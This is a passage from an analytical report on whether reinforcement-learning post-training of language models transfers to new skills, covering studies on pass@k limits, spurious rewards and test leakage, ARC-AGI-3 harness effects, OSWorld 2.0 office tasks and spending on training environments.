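The gains on other skills are small, and some may be noise. Two measurements of the model from the instruction-following stage gave 71.1% and 73.4% on GPQA, a difference almost as large as the later gain from tool use. On the 2025 AIME, which has only 30 problems, one unchanged model's scores differed by 4.6 points across repeated tests. These stages therefore did little to raise mathematics or science scores and didn't clearly harm them.

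Xiaomi's and Amazon's results may not conflict. Amazon's coding-agent stage used about 4,000 tasks and stopped when the available computing ran out, while Xiaomi's used about 120,000. Amazon's gains on its own targets were small, which left little to transfer. A developer could find out whether scale explains the difference by testing a model on mathematics and science at several points in a much longer run and publishing the scores.

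The Amazon pipeline also hints at transfer that a simple before-and-after test misses. Instruction-following practice produced larger gains when the model had already practised reasoning than when it had only been trained by imitation, and the difference was largest on the most complex instructions. As with XLand's broadly trained agent, earlier practice seems to have made later learning easier. If this holds generally, a developer with a broadly trained model might need fewer tasks in each new environment, even if the model can't do the new work without practice.

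Some gains didn't last. The final model scored 65.6% on SWE-bench Verified, the same as before its coding-agent practice and 2.2 points below its peak. Chang and colleagues didn't run the test between the last two stages, so they can't tell which one undid the gain. Earlier in the pipeline, the GPQA score was 73.5% before practice on programming contests and 67.9% after it, though the two figures come from separate evaluations. Like Yin and colleagues' experiment with mathematics and chat, these drops suggest that later practice can erode earlier skills, so developers may need to keep training models in old environments while adding new ones.

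### Other explanations for the gains

The software gain may come from imitation, because in the office run the model imitated its teacher, Kimi K2.6, before RL, and the "before" score was measured before both stages. Kimi K2.6 may have passed on careful work habits that it learned partly from its own training in code. If so, the gain shows that a weaker model can learn good habits from a stronger one, and the 363 office environments only provided the setting. Mehta and colleagues say they didn't design the experiment to separate the effects of the two stages. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with tool environments, most of the total gain came from imitation.

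This explanation doesn't apply to Surge AI's coding run, which used RL alone, or to Amazon's stage-by-stage comparisons, which all start after the imitation training. But Amazon's imitation training used about 9 million examples, including more than 4 million of tool use and coding agents, so its later results show what RL adds to a model that has already seen many examples of every kind of work.

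Long tool-use tasks may also teach a model the format of such tasks, including how to write valid calls, cope with long outputs, avoid getting stuck and hand in a result. These skills raise its score on any test with tools, even if it hasn't become better at the work itself. The office run shows signs of this, since the model sometimes repeated a faulty tool call during training until it ran out of space. In an earlier evaluation, scores on Toolathlon's office tasks rose from zero to 16.5%, which might mostly reflect learning to produce something gradable. In the same evaluation, finance scores rose 10.1 points from 25% and shopping scores rose 11.5 points from 50%. Learning the format alone explains these gains less easily.

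Learning the format is a poor explanation for the gains in Surge AI's coding run, because the starting model was already a practised coding agent and most of its failures on DeepSWE were nearly complete solutions. The model also improved on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where the harness had different tools, prompts and control flow from the one used in training.

A model needs to learn a format only once, so if most of the office run's gain on outside tests came from learning to work through long tasks, a second set of 363 office tasks wouldn't produce that gain again. Yin and colleagues saw something similar in their short runs, where almost any practice brought the first gains. A developer could estimate how much of the gain came from learning the format by training a copy of the model on long tool-use tasks that need little thought, such as copying records between programs, and comparing its gain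 on outside tests with the gain from real office work.

Surge AI's results are also the most exposed to selective reporting. The company employs the researchers behind the coding, customer-support and office experiments, and it sells training environments, so it has a commercial reason to show that a few hundred or a few thousand expert-written tasks bring broad gains. Outsiders can't know whether it left out runs whose gains failed to transfer.

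The researchers took some precautions. In the coding study, they decided in advance to test the final model, tuned no settings on the benchmarks and stated that they ran only the six benchmarks. They also reported intervals that include zero. In the office study, they did not use outside tests to make training decisions, although Toolathlon results had influenced their choice of starting model and teacher. They reported small losses on two parts of BFCL, even though the total rose. The study's τ²-Bench figures come from an earlier evaluation than the other scores in the table.

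Amazon and Xiaomi don't have the same stake in selling environments, but both want their models to look good. After the contest-programming stage, Chang and colleagues carried forward the version of the model that scored highest on LiveCodeBench, which may exaggerate that stage's 7.3-point gain. This choice inflates the LiveCodeBench score more than the scores on other skills, so it could make transfer look weaker than it is.

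None of these studies compares office training with an equal budget of software training, which would be the most useful test of whether a developer needs environments for both. Ritchie and colleagues point out that they didn't run this comparison. If a copy of their model trained on software tasks had gained 7 points on SWE-Bench Pro, the 5.8 points gained from office training would have been nearly as good. If the copy had gained 30 points, the gain from office training would be a useful by-product, but a company that wanted a model good at software engineering would still have to build software environments.

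## Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills or draws out pretrained ones

After Surge AI trained a model on office tasks that involved no software, the model ran software tests about twice as often. RL may have taught it to check its work. But its pretraining text must have included many examples of people checking theirs, so RL may only have made an existing habit more frequent. The answer affects how many environments developers need. If RL mostly draws out what a model learned in pretraining, a few environments could bring out many skills, but the pretraining data would limit what the model can do. If RL teaches new skills, the model needs practice at each one, and someone has to build the environments for it.

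*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) argues that post-training can never elicit a capability that the model didn't acquire in pretraining.

### Giving the base model more attempts

A model that fails a problem once may still be able to solve it. If it has a 1% chance on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models up to 1,024 attempts at each problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded, a score called pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. If RL taught new skills, the trained model should solve some problems that its base model never solves.

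Yue and colleagues found almost no new skills after reinforcement learning (RL). They compared models of 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after RL on mathematics, code and problems with pictures. The trained models did better on a single attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. A 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME at least once. Its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a subset of about 50 programming contest problems, a model solved 23 before RL and 20 afterwards, and only one of the 20 was a problem it had not solved before.

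They also followed one model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it trained on 2,000 olympiad-style problems. The table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Held-out problems, 1 attempt | Held-out problems, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
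| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

RL made the model much more reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally, while the range of problems it could solve at all shrank slightly. Early in training, scores improved on all three sets of problems, but later gains were mostly limited to the training problems. Between steps 150 and 450, the one-attempt score rose by 16.4 points on the training problems, 3.2 on held-out problems from the same collection and 1.9 on MATH-500.

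Lucky guesses could inflate the base model's score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the correct one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems. Leaving out one ambiguous case, the base model had reasoned correctly at least once on five of six problems, and the trained model on four of six. Guessing is less of a concern for the code results, because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

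One of the base model's solutions shows that it could check its work without any RL. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of the listed items. The model first got a negative number, noted that this was impossible and started again. It then reached the equation 900 = 1924, rejected that too, and found the right answer, 73, by another route. But Yue and colleagues picked this solution out of 2,048 attempts, and a user can't rely on a habit that seldom leads to the right answer. Making such habits reliable may be as useful to a customer as teaching new ones.

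Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, had the base version of Qwen3-4B write solutions to 120 AIME problems. They used the RL-trained version to choose the next token only where the two versions' most likely tokens differed, which was at about 4% of positions. The base model alone solved 10.0% of problems per attempt, the trained model 19.3% and the combination 18.4%. Just making the base model start with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, raised its score to 13.2%.

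So the base model could write most of a good solution if something steered it at a few points, but it couldn't do the steering itself. When Zhang and colleagues forced the same opening and made the base model use its own most probable token at those points, it scored only 14.7%. RL had changed which direction the model took, which is hard to classify as either teaching a skill or drawing one out.

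### One practice problem

If a model already has the skills, it might need very little practice to bring them out. In *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B repeatedly on a single mathematics problem. Its MATH-500 score rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same as after training on 1,209 problems. Its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%, compared with 35.9% for the larger set.

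One of the problems that worked well asks for a wind speed, given how pressure on a sail depends on the sail's area and the cube of the speed. The base model usually got everything right except the last step, the cube root of 2,048. The cube root is about 12.7, but the reference answer was 12.8, so the grader marked the more accurate answer wrong. It is hard to see what mathematics the model could have learned from this problem. The model got it right almost every time before step 100, yet its benchmark average rose by another 3.4 points over the next 1,440 steps.

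Part of the gain came from fixing the format of the answers. Wang and colleagues say this explains most of the improvement from training on some single problems, and a similarly large part of the improvement from training on the full set. Even with only one problem, the model practiced a lot, making 1,024 attempts per step and over a million in all. Training on problems that the model could hardly ever solve worked poorly, as expected from the dead zone.

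*One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026) reports that training on a single well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology, and that an artificial problem mixing several subjects works better. These experiments support Yin and colleagues' finding that almost any practice produces the first gains, but they don't show that one problem is enough for later gains.

### Random rewards and leaked tests

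*Spurious Rewards* (2025) tested reinforcement learning with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with these rewards, compared with 29.1 with correct ones. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so this looked like strong evidence that reinforcement learning draws out pretrained skills. But Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards, and Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME.

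Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen's training data included test problems. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. It reproduced the rest of the problem exactly in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a newer benchmark, neither model reproduced the rest of any problem exactly. Qwen's pretraining data evidently included many of the MATH-500 problems, often with their solutions.

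They also explain how random rewards could bring out memorised answers. GRPO limits how far one update can move a token's probability, typically to 20% in either direction. Within those limits, random pushes up and down cancel out. Past them, only pushes back toward the starting probability remain. A token that starts at 85% can't rise by 20%, since that would take it to 102%, so it can only pass the lower limit, and any net push on it is upward. Tokens that were already likely therefore become more likely. *Checking the Checkers* cites a rival study that found this effect too small to matter.

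To rule out memorization, Wu and colleagues randomly generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady improvement, random rewards gave unstable and marginal gains, and inverted rewards quickly ruined the model's performance. After training with correct rewards, Qwen beat the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. That is some evidence that reinforcement learning teaches new skills, but 16 attempts is a much weaker test than Yue's 256 or 1,024.

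Leaked tests also weaken Yue's comparison, since many of the base models were Qwen2.5 models and the tests included MATH-500 and the 2024 AIME. If a base model reproduced a memorised solution once in 256 attempts, the problem would count as one it can solve. Leakage probably doesn't explain the whole result, because Yue and colleagues saw the same pattern on programming problems from August 2024 to January 2025, which are much less likely to have been in the pretraining text.

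Researchers still disagree about whether random rewards improve models. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that wrong rewards substantially improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo-2, and attributes the gains to memorisation. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards didn't reliably help. Gains that come from recalling test answers wouldn't help a model with a customer's new task, so they are poor evidence that a few training environments would be enough.

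### Warming up on logic puzzles

Shrestha, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Warm Up Before You Train*, gave models general practice before training them on a subject. The models learned to imitate long solutions by QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, to Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which the solver works out which characters always tell the truth and which always lie. This warm-up raised Qwen2.5-14B's MATH-500 score from 55.6% to 77.4%, close to the 80.2% that another team had reached with full RL on mathematics. It raised the 3-billion-parameter model's scores by 10.2 points on mathematics and 15.3 points on code.

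They then trained the smaller model with RL on 100 mathematics problems. It scored 64.5%, compared with 63.2% for a copy that skipped the warm-up and trained on all 7,500. If this held for larger models and harder work, a developer might still need tasks in each domain, but perhaps only a hundred per domain.

Logic puzzles can't teach a model algebra, so the model must have known the algebra already. The warm-up probably added a way of working. When the model imitated short solutions without any reflection, its mathematics score fell to 11%. But the model learned this way of working by imitating a stronger model, so the warm-up is evidence about imitation rather than RL. Yue and colleagues found that imitation can widen a model's abilities, since a model that had imitated DeepSeek-R1's solutions beat its base model however many attempts the two were given.

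The warm-up didn't help on history questions. RL alone raised the score by 14.8 points, but the warm-up and RL together raised it by only 10.8. Shrestha and colleagues think this is because short answers suit factual questions, and the warmed-up model had learned to write long ones. But the warmed-up model generally kept its other skills better during RL. Without the warm-up, RL on coding problems lowered the mathematics score by 13.8 points.

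### Combining skills the model already has

The best evidence that RL teaches new skills comes from tasks that researchers invented, so that pretraining can't have included them. Suppose that one made-up function reverses a word and another doubles its first letter. A model may know both and still fail to apply one to the result of the other. According to Qu's *Primitives and Paths* (2026), Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught models such text functions separately and withheld the combinations. RL then taught the models to combine the functions, and the ability carried over to new cases. Practice on shallow combinations also helped with deeper ones.

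This is a new skill, but the model built it from parts it already had. Qu tested whether having the parts is enough, using synthetic tasks and three small language models. Models that performed each step reliably could still fail to improve under RL if they never produced a complete solution during training. Giving models a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps, enough for them to succeed occasionally, led to substantial gains from RL.

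RL can therefore teach a model to combine skills only if some of its attempts already succeed. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point and proposes a curriculum as the remedy. This is consistent with Zeng and colleagues' puzzle experiments, in which adaptive difficulty succeeded.

### Longer runs

Short training runs might miss skills that take a long time to develop. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites ProRL, the small model that Zeng and colleagues later trained on puzzles, as evidence that prolonged RL can produce behaviour that the base model never shows, even under extensive sampling. It also warns that researchers usually can't tell whether the base model lacked such behaviour or only rarely produced it.

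Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, reached a different result with a later version of ProRL and 19 other released models. They had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and all of them started from models that already reasoned at length. Yang, an independent researcher, gave every model eight attempts per problem and split each gain into three parts:

- finishing, or giving an answer before the token limit;
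- reliability, or being right more often once finished;
- reach, or solving problems that the starting model finished and got wrong all eight times, minus the reverse.

Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. Of the 144 physics problems that only a trained model solved, about five (3.5%) held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

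ProRL's entire gain on physics came from finishing more often within its limit of about 8,000 tokens. The starting models could often solve such problems with more tokens. On problems where the trained models did better at about 4,000 tokens, the starting models scored 44% and the trained models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the starting models reached 80%. Training greatly reduced the computing needed but added little knowledge.

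This doesn't refute the claim about ProRL. Its training included logic puzzles, which Yang didn't test. Cheng and colleagues found that models improved at logic mainly by training on it, so a new ability would be more likely to appear in logic than in physics. Yang's main physics set also left out problems that one base model could never solve, which limited the room for new successes, although a check on 671 unfiltered problems led to the same conclusion.

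Yang's results also measure transfer, because all 20 models trained on competition mathematics, and nearly all of those whose developers state the mixture trained on almost no physics. Better reliability added an average of 3.2 points on physics for the 16 models whose starting versions had enough tokens to finish. It added 8.1 points on recent competition mathematics for models whose starting versions nearly always finished. The groups and tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a good part of the reliability gain carries over to a neighbouring subject.

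### What developers would have to supply

Qu argues that whether RL teaches new skills or draws out pretrained ones depends on what the model can do before RL starts. Qu proposes measuring how often the model already produces complete solutions and whether it can perform each step when given the steps separately. The table adapts Qu's scheme to a developer's choices.

| Before RL, the model... | RL can... | The developer needs... |
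|---|---|---|
| performs each step and sometimes succeeds | make success reliable | ordinary practice |
| performs each step but almost never succeeds | teach it to combine the steps, if some attempts succeed | easier versions, partial credit or worked examples, then practice |
| can't perform some of the steps | do little | more training text or worked examples before RL |

The results of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which applied RL to versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages of pretraining, fit the scheme. Later versions improved, but early ones barely did, even with correct rewards. The early versions had the same environment but hadn't yet learned enough to benefit from it.

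Surge AI's office run started closer to the second row than the first, so the researchers added imitation and partial credit. They gave the starting model only four attempts per task, which doesn't show whether it would have solved most tasks in 256. The success rate might also vary a lot with the harness, since a small mistake with a tool can make the model fail a long task it otherwise understands.

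Even clear evidence that RL draws out pretrained skills wouldn't prove that a few environments are enough, because RL might draw out only the skills it practises. In Yue's run, most of the later gain was limited to the training problems, although the base model could already solve two-thirds of the held-out problems at least once. Skills that RL teaches can also transfer, as happened with the invented functions. The number of environments needed depends on how far the gains from each one transfer, which developers have to measure directly.

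These experiments also don't show what happens in the largest training runs. The biggest models in them have 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the tasks require a single written answer. Yue and colleagues left open whether much more RL could push a model past its base, and suggested that practice with many turns in an environment might produce experience that pretraining doesn't contain. Testing this with their method would take a lot of agent time. Giving the base model 256 attempts at each of 100 hour-long tasks would take 25,600 hours, and the trained model would need the same test.

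## What released frontier models show

Anyone can test a released model, and the leading ones have probably had far more reinforcement learning than the models in most published experiments, so they should be the best place to look for transfer. But their developers don't publish lists of the environments they used, so a good score on a task that looks unfamiliar may reflect undisclosed training on similar tasks. The secrecy is partly deliberate. According to ChinaTalk, American laboratories may pay up to four or five times more for exclusive environments, which helps keep their training recipes confidential.

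Failures are easier to interpret than successes. If a model does badly at some kind of work, either its training didn't transfer to that work or something in the test got in its way. A success is good evidence of transfer only if the model could not have been trained for the test.

### Games built to be unfamiliar

The ARC Prize Foundation tried to build such a test in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of 135 small games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but isn't told the rules or the goal. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The designers left out numbers, letters and recognisable pictures, and tried to make the games unlike existing video games. They treated two games as too alike if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions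 put together. Under Zhang and colleagues' scheme these are new environments and not just new tasks, because the rules change from game to game even though the screen and controls stay much the same.

The foundation says people can solve all of the games. Ten people tried each one, and the foundation considered including only games that at least two of them finished, so the claim means that some people can solve each game the first time they see it.

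The foundation published only 25 games, which are easier than the rest. It keeps 55 for testing models through their developers' online services, which carries a small risk of leaks, and another 55 for a competition. The hidden games mostly use mechanics that don't appear in the public ones. The official leaderboard leaves out scores on the public games because a developer could train on them directly. To show how little such a score means, the foundation released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) compared coding agents on the public games, and its results have the same weakness. Two of the models it tested came out after the games did, so they could have been trained on them. The paper hid the games' names, but a model could still recognise a game by how it looks or behaves.

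A developer could also generate thousands of similar games and train on those, which the foundation calls domain-specific overfitting. It believes something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. Its evidence is that Gemini 3, given a prompt with grids of numbers and no mention of ARC or colours, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, as the ARC tasks do. That strongly suggests the training data included ARC material. It doesn't show that Google trained the model on similar generated tasks, because the material could have come from the public ARC tasks, which anyone can download.

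### From half a percent to full marks

Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how many moves a model uses as well as whether it completes each level. For each level, the foundation divides the number of moves a typical successful person needed by the number the model used, then squares the result. A model that uses twice as many moves as the person gets 25% for the level, and one that uses ten times as many gets 1%.

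When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 later scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another.

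ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the difference. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condensed the history when it grew long. At the lowest reasoning setting above none, switching to the Provider Adapter harness raised Astra's score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Scores on the Standard harness therefore depend heavily on how well a model performs without its earlier reasoning. OpenAI had already complained about this, saying that two settings tripled its ARC-AGI-3 scores. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that press coverage, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol had used the Standard harness. With both models on the Standard harness,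 the rise is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still very large.

Other developers have since caught up. ARC Prize's *Results* gives scores on all three of its tests for nine models from October and November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | ARC-AGI-3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | 95.8 | 100.00 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5 | 94.2 | 99.09 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5 | 93.8 | 97.72 |
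| Gemini 4 Argon | 98.5 | 91.3 | 97.46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5 | 78.1 | 5.81 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 89.0 | 61.3 | 2.82 |
| Inkling 2 Small | 96.5 | 81.7 | 2.55 |
| Muse Spark Open | 89.0 | 57.5 | 0.42 |
| Mercury 3 Preview | 88.5 | 61.8 | 0.17 |

All nine models do well on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, but on the games four score above 97% and five score below 6%. The weaker five's skill at puzzles carried over very little to the games. Some of this gap could come from the harness, because the list gives one figure per model and doesn't separate the model's effect from the harness's. Still, a model that had learned to work out unfamiliar rules in general should have scored above 6%.

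### What the games say about transfer

In March, the foundation argued that models failed because reasoning models can automate a domain only if the base model knows enough about it and its answers can be checked exactly. Models therefore "remain bound to task-specific training", it argued. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) likewise found that models' reasoning is limited by the knowledge they cover. Models failed ARC-AGI-3 for less than six months, although on that view they should have kept failing until somebody trained one on similar games.

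Either that view was too pessimistic or somebody did the training. ARC Prize's analysis of Astra describes impressive play. In the Provider Adapter harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. It wrote itself notes in a compact shorthand, recording where objects were and what each control did. In another setup, where it could run code, it built small programs for each game, including one that modelled guards' patrols in a maze. But a model could have learned these methods from thousands of generated games or from ordinary coding work, and its play would look much the same either way.

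Only the developers know whether they trained on lookalike games, but the result would show some transfer either way. Barring leaks, the models hadn't practised the 55 hidden games, whose designers made them different from the public ones and from each other. If the developers did train on lookalikes, one family of generated games would have prepared the models for new games with different rules, as XLand's worlds did for its agent, though that would still be transfer within one domain. If they didn't, the transfer would be much more remarkable, because practice at code, mathematics and office work would have taught the models to explore a world without instructions.

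Games that weren't designed as tests provide a little evidence of transfer. OpenAI cites a demonstration in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. But Sol had also beaten the original Slay the Spire, which players have written about extensively, so only the details of the new game were unfamiliar.

### Models that improve at everything at once

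A new frontier model usually beats its predecessor on many seemingly unrelated tests, which looks like broad transfer. Epoch AI ranked models on 17 benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings agreed. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same type, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different types, so a model's rank on a mathematics test predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

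Epoch warns that the choice of models inflates such correlations. The oldest models will score lowest on any benchmark that covers models from 2019 to 2025. Each correlation is also imprecise because few models have scores on both benchmarks.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that accounts for as much as possible of the variation between models. The best single sum accounts for about half of it, and every benchmark listed in that sum has a positive weight. A model's overall level is therefore a good guide to how it will do on any one test. Many model-and-benchmark pairs had no score, and Epoch filled the gaps using the five most similar cases, which probably makes the results look somewhat more uniform than they are. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study from 2023 found a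 single general factor, but another found three, covering reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

A later model could outscore an earlier one on every test whether or not practice transfers. If practice never transfers, a company could raise its scores on twenty kinds of work by buying environments for all of them and, a year later, spending five times as much on the same twenty. If transfer is perfect, it could get the same scores by spending the extra money on coding alone. Epoch calls the first case the "contingent" world, in which companies do separate work for each ability because customers want them all, and the second the "deep" world, in which a single underlying ability drives everything.

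The two worlds differ when a company neglects some skill. In Epoch's data, the largest pattern after general capability separated Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. The Claude models were better than their overall level predicted at agentic tasks, and worse at tests of vision and the hardest mathematics. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and the extra skill evidently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. Epoch takes this as a bit of evidence for the contingent world. The evidence is weak because the pattern barely stands out from noise, and the models that show it most strongly, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, are all well behind today's.

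Epoch suggests testing models on a task so odd that no developer would have trained for it, then checking whether the scores still track general capability. But choosing such a task requires knowing what the models were trained on. Tests on which the best models do badly also tend to attract attention, so the odd tasks people hear about aren't a fair sample.

### Long office work

Patel's main example of weak transfer was computer work, and evidence from June 2026 gives him some support. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), built by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks that take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent files an expense claim. It has to find the right amount in messy receipts, trace the order through email and a bank account, and recover employee details from an old report. A new email changes the task partway through, and at one point the records conflict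 and the agent should ask the user.

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6% of the jobs in full and scored 54.8% with partial credit. If the jobs it completed earned full credit, it averaged about 43% on the others, which is well short of finishing them. It scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, an older test with much shorter tasks.

The agents could operate the programs and write code. They failed because they forgot stated constraints, missed information that arrived midway, guessed when they should have asked, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes. The habits they lacked are close to those that Surge AI's researchers think their models learned from a few hundred or a few thousand tasks. Opus 4.8 has almost certainly had far more practice than that in coding, where checking helps, but it still didn't check reliably in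 a long office job.

The June result is a fairly clean test because the models existed before the jobs became public. XLANG Lab then released the jobs, the imitation websites and recordings of the agents' attempts, all of which a developer could train on. The table shows scores from the original paper and some reported since.

| Model | Completed in full (%) | Partial credit (%) | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
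| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6 | 54.8 | XLANG Lab |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 21.2 | 53.3 | Its developer |
| Claude Fable 5 | 36.1 | 72.9 | Anthropic, August version |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.6 | 75.4 | Anthropic, August version |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7 | 77.9 | Anthropic, August version |

The Qwen figures come from *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes a model with more than a trillion parameters built for computer use. Vellum, a software company, reproduces Anthropic's table in its blog. Steel.dev, which keeps a leaderboard, notes that Anthropic changed some tasks and the grading for the Fable 5.1 run, so the table does not establish that scores have doubled since June. The three Claude models in Anthropic's own table are easier to compare with each other, and their scores rose by a few points at a time. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 89.3% on a later version,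 OSWorld 2.1, but does not specify whether that is full completion or partial credit.

OpenAI reports a score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, which Steel.dev lists as partial credit on a subset of the tasks. The same model got nearly full marks on the games in ARC-AGI-3. This suggests that unfamiliar rules are not the main obstacle, because pretraining text describes office work such as email and spreadsheets extensively, while the games' designers tried to make them unlike anything a model had read about.

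The games are simpler in other ways. Nothing moves until the player does, and the rules and goal are fixed, whereas in the office jobs the facts are scattered across programs and can change halfway through. This difference resembles the gap between practice and real use that Millidge and Schulman described. The OSWorld failures suggest that training on longer jobs with interruptions and missing information, set in programs the model already knows, might help more than adding copies of unfamiliar programs.

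### Research that no rule can grade

AI research includes both kinds of work that Amodei distinguished. A program can check whether code runs or whether a model trains faster, but a person has to judge whether a finding is interesting or whether the experiment supports it.

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, that by its own measurements it had an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set the priorities. Even on these well-defined tasks, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful ones that took four to eight hours, according to the news site Help Net Security.

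Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave research questions from two unpublished projects to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original researchers rejected both of the resulting papers. A further run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same result.

This is what weak transfer from checkable to uncheckable work would look like, and Amodei said he could imagine this failure. But there were only two projects, and the original researchers were unusually well placed to judge the work because they had thought about the same question for much longer than anyone else. The engineering isn't clear evidence of transfer either, because AI companies have good reason to train their models on AI engineering and plenty of their own work to turn into tasks.

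### Successive models on one base

Companies often release several models from one round of pretraining. If two models share a base, any difference between them comes from post-training, and the pattern of gains would show how far its effects spread. ChinaTalk says that Claude Opus 5 and 5.5 share a base, as do GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6. Without confirmation from Anthropic or OpenAI, an outsider could easily mistake the effects of new pretraining for transfer.

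Even a confirmed pair would not separate the effects of RL from those of imitation. ChinaTalk reports that most of the post-training gains in Mistral Large 4 came from RL, while imitation seems to have contributed more in Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6.

A newer model's higher score doesn't show what the model practised in training. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments, and by 6.2 points on an internal test drawn from consulting, finance and design. OpenAI also says that it trained the new model to follow the templates professionals supply for slides, spreadsheets and documents, so some of the gain in office work probably came from practising office work rather than from a general improvement.

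## What laboratories spend on environments and what the spending shows

AI companies rarely disclose what they train on, but outsiders know a little about what they buy because the firms that sell them environments talk to reporters and investors. These purchases seem to be evidence about transfer, since a laboratory wouldn't need to pay for a practice spreadsheet if training on code and mathematics taught a model to use one. Patel's Excel argument relies on this reasoning. Rising spending appears to strengthen it, but most of the published figures include other kinds of training data, and many come from unnamed sources or from the sellers themselves.

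### From mathematics problems to simulated companies

The first reasoning models practised mostly on mathematics and code, much of which was cheap to collect. DeepMath-103K, the set of mathematics problems that Zeng and colleagues compared with their puzzles, cost roughly $1.30 a problem to build, excluding computing time. Programs can extract coding tasks from the history of public software projects. *RL Environments and RL for Science* describes a pipeline called SWE-rebench that started from 450,000 proposed code changes. It kept those with tests and a clear description of the problem, ran the tests before and after each change, and ended with 21,336 usable tasks. DeepSeek used 24,667 coding tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub to train its V3.2 model.

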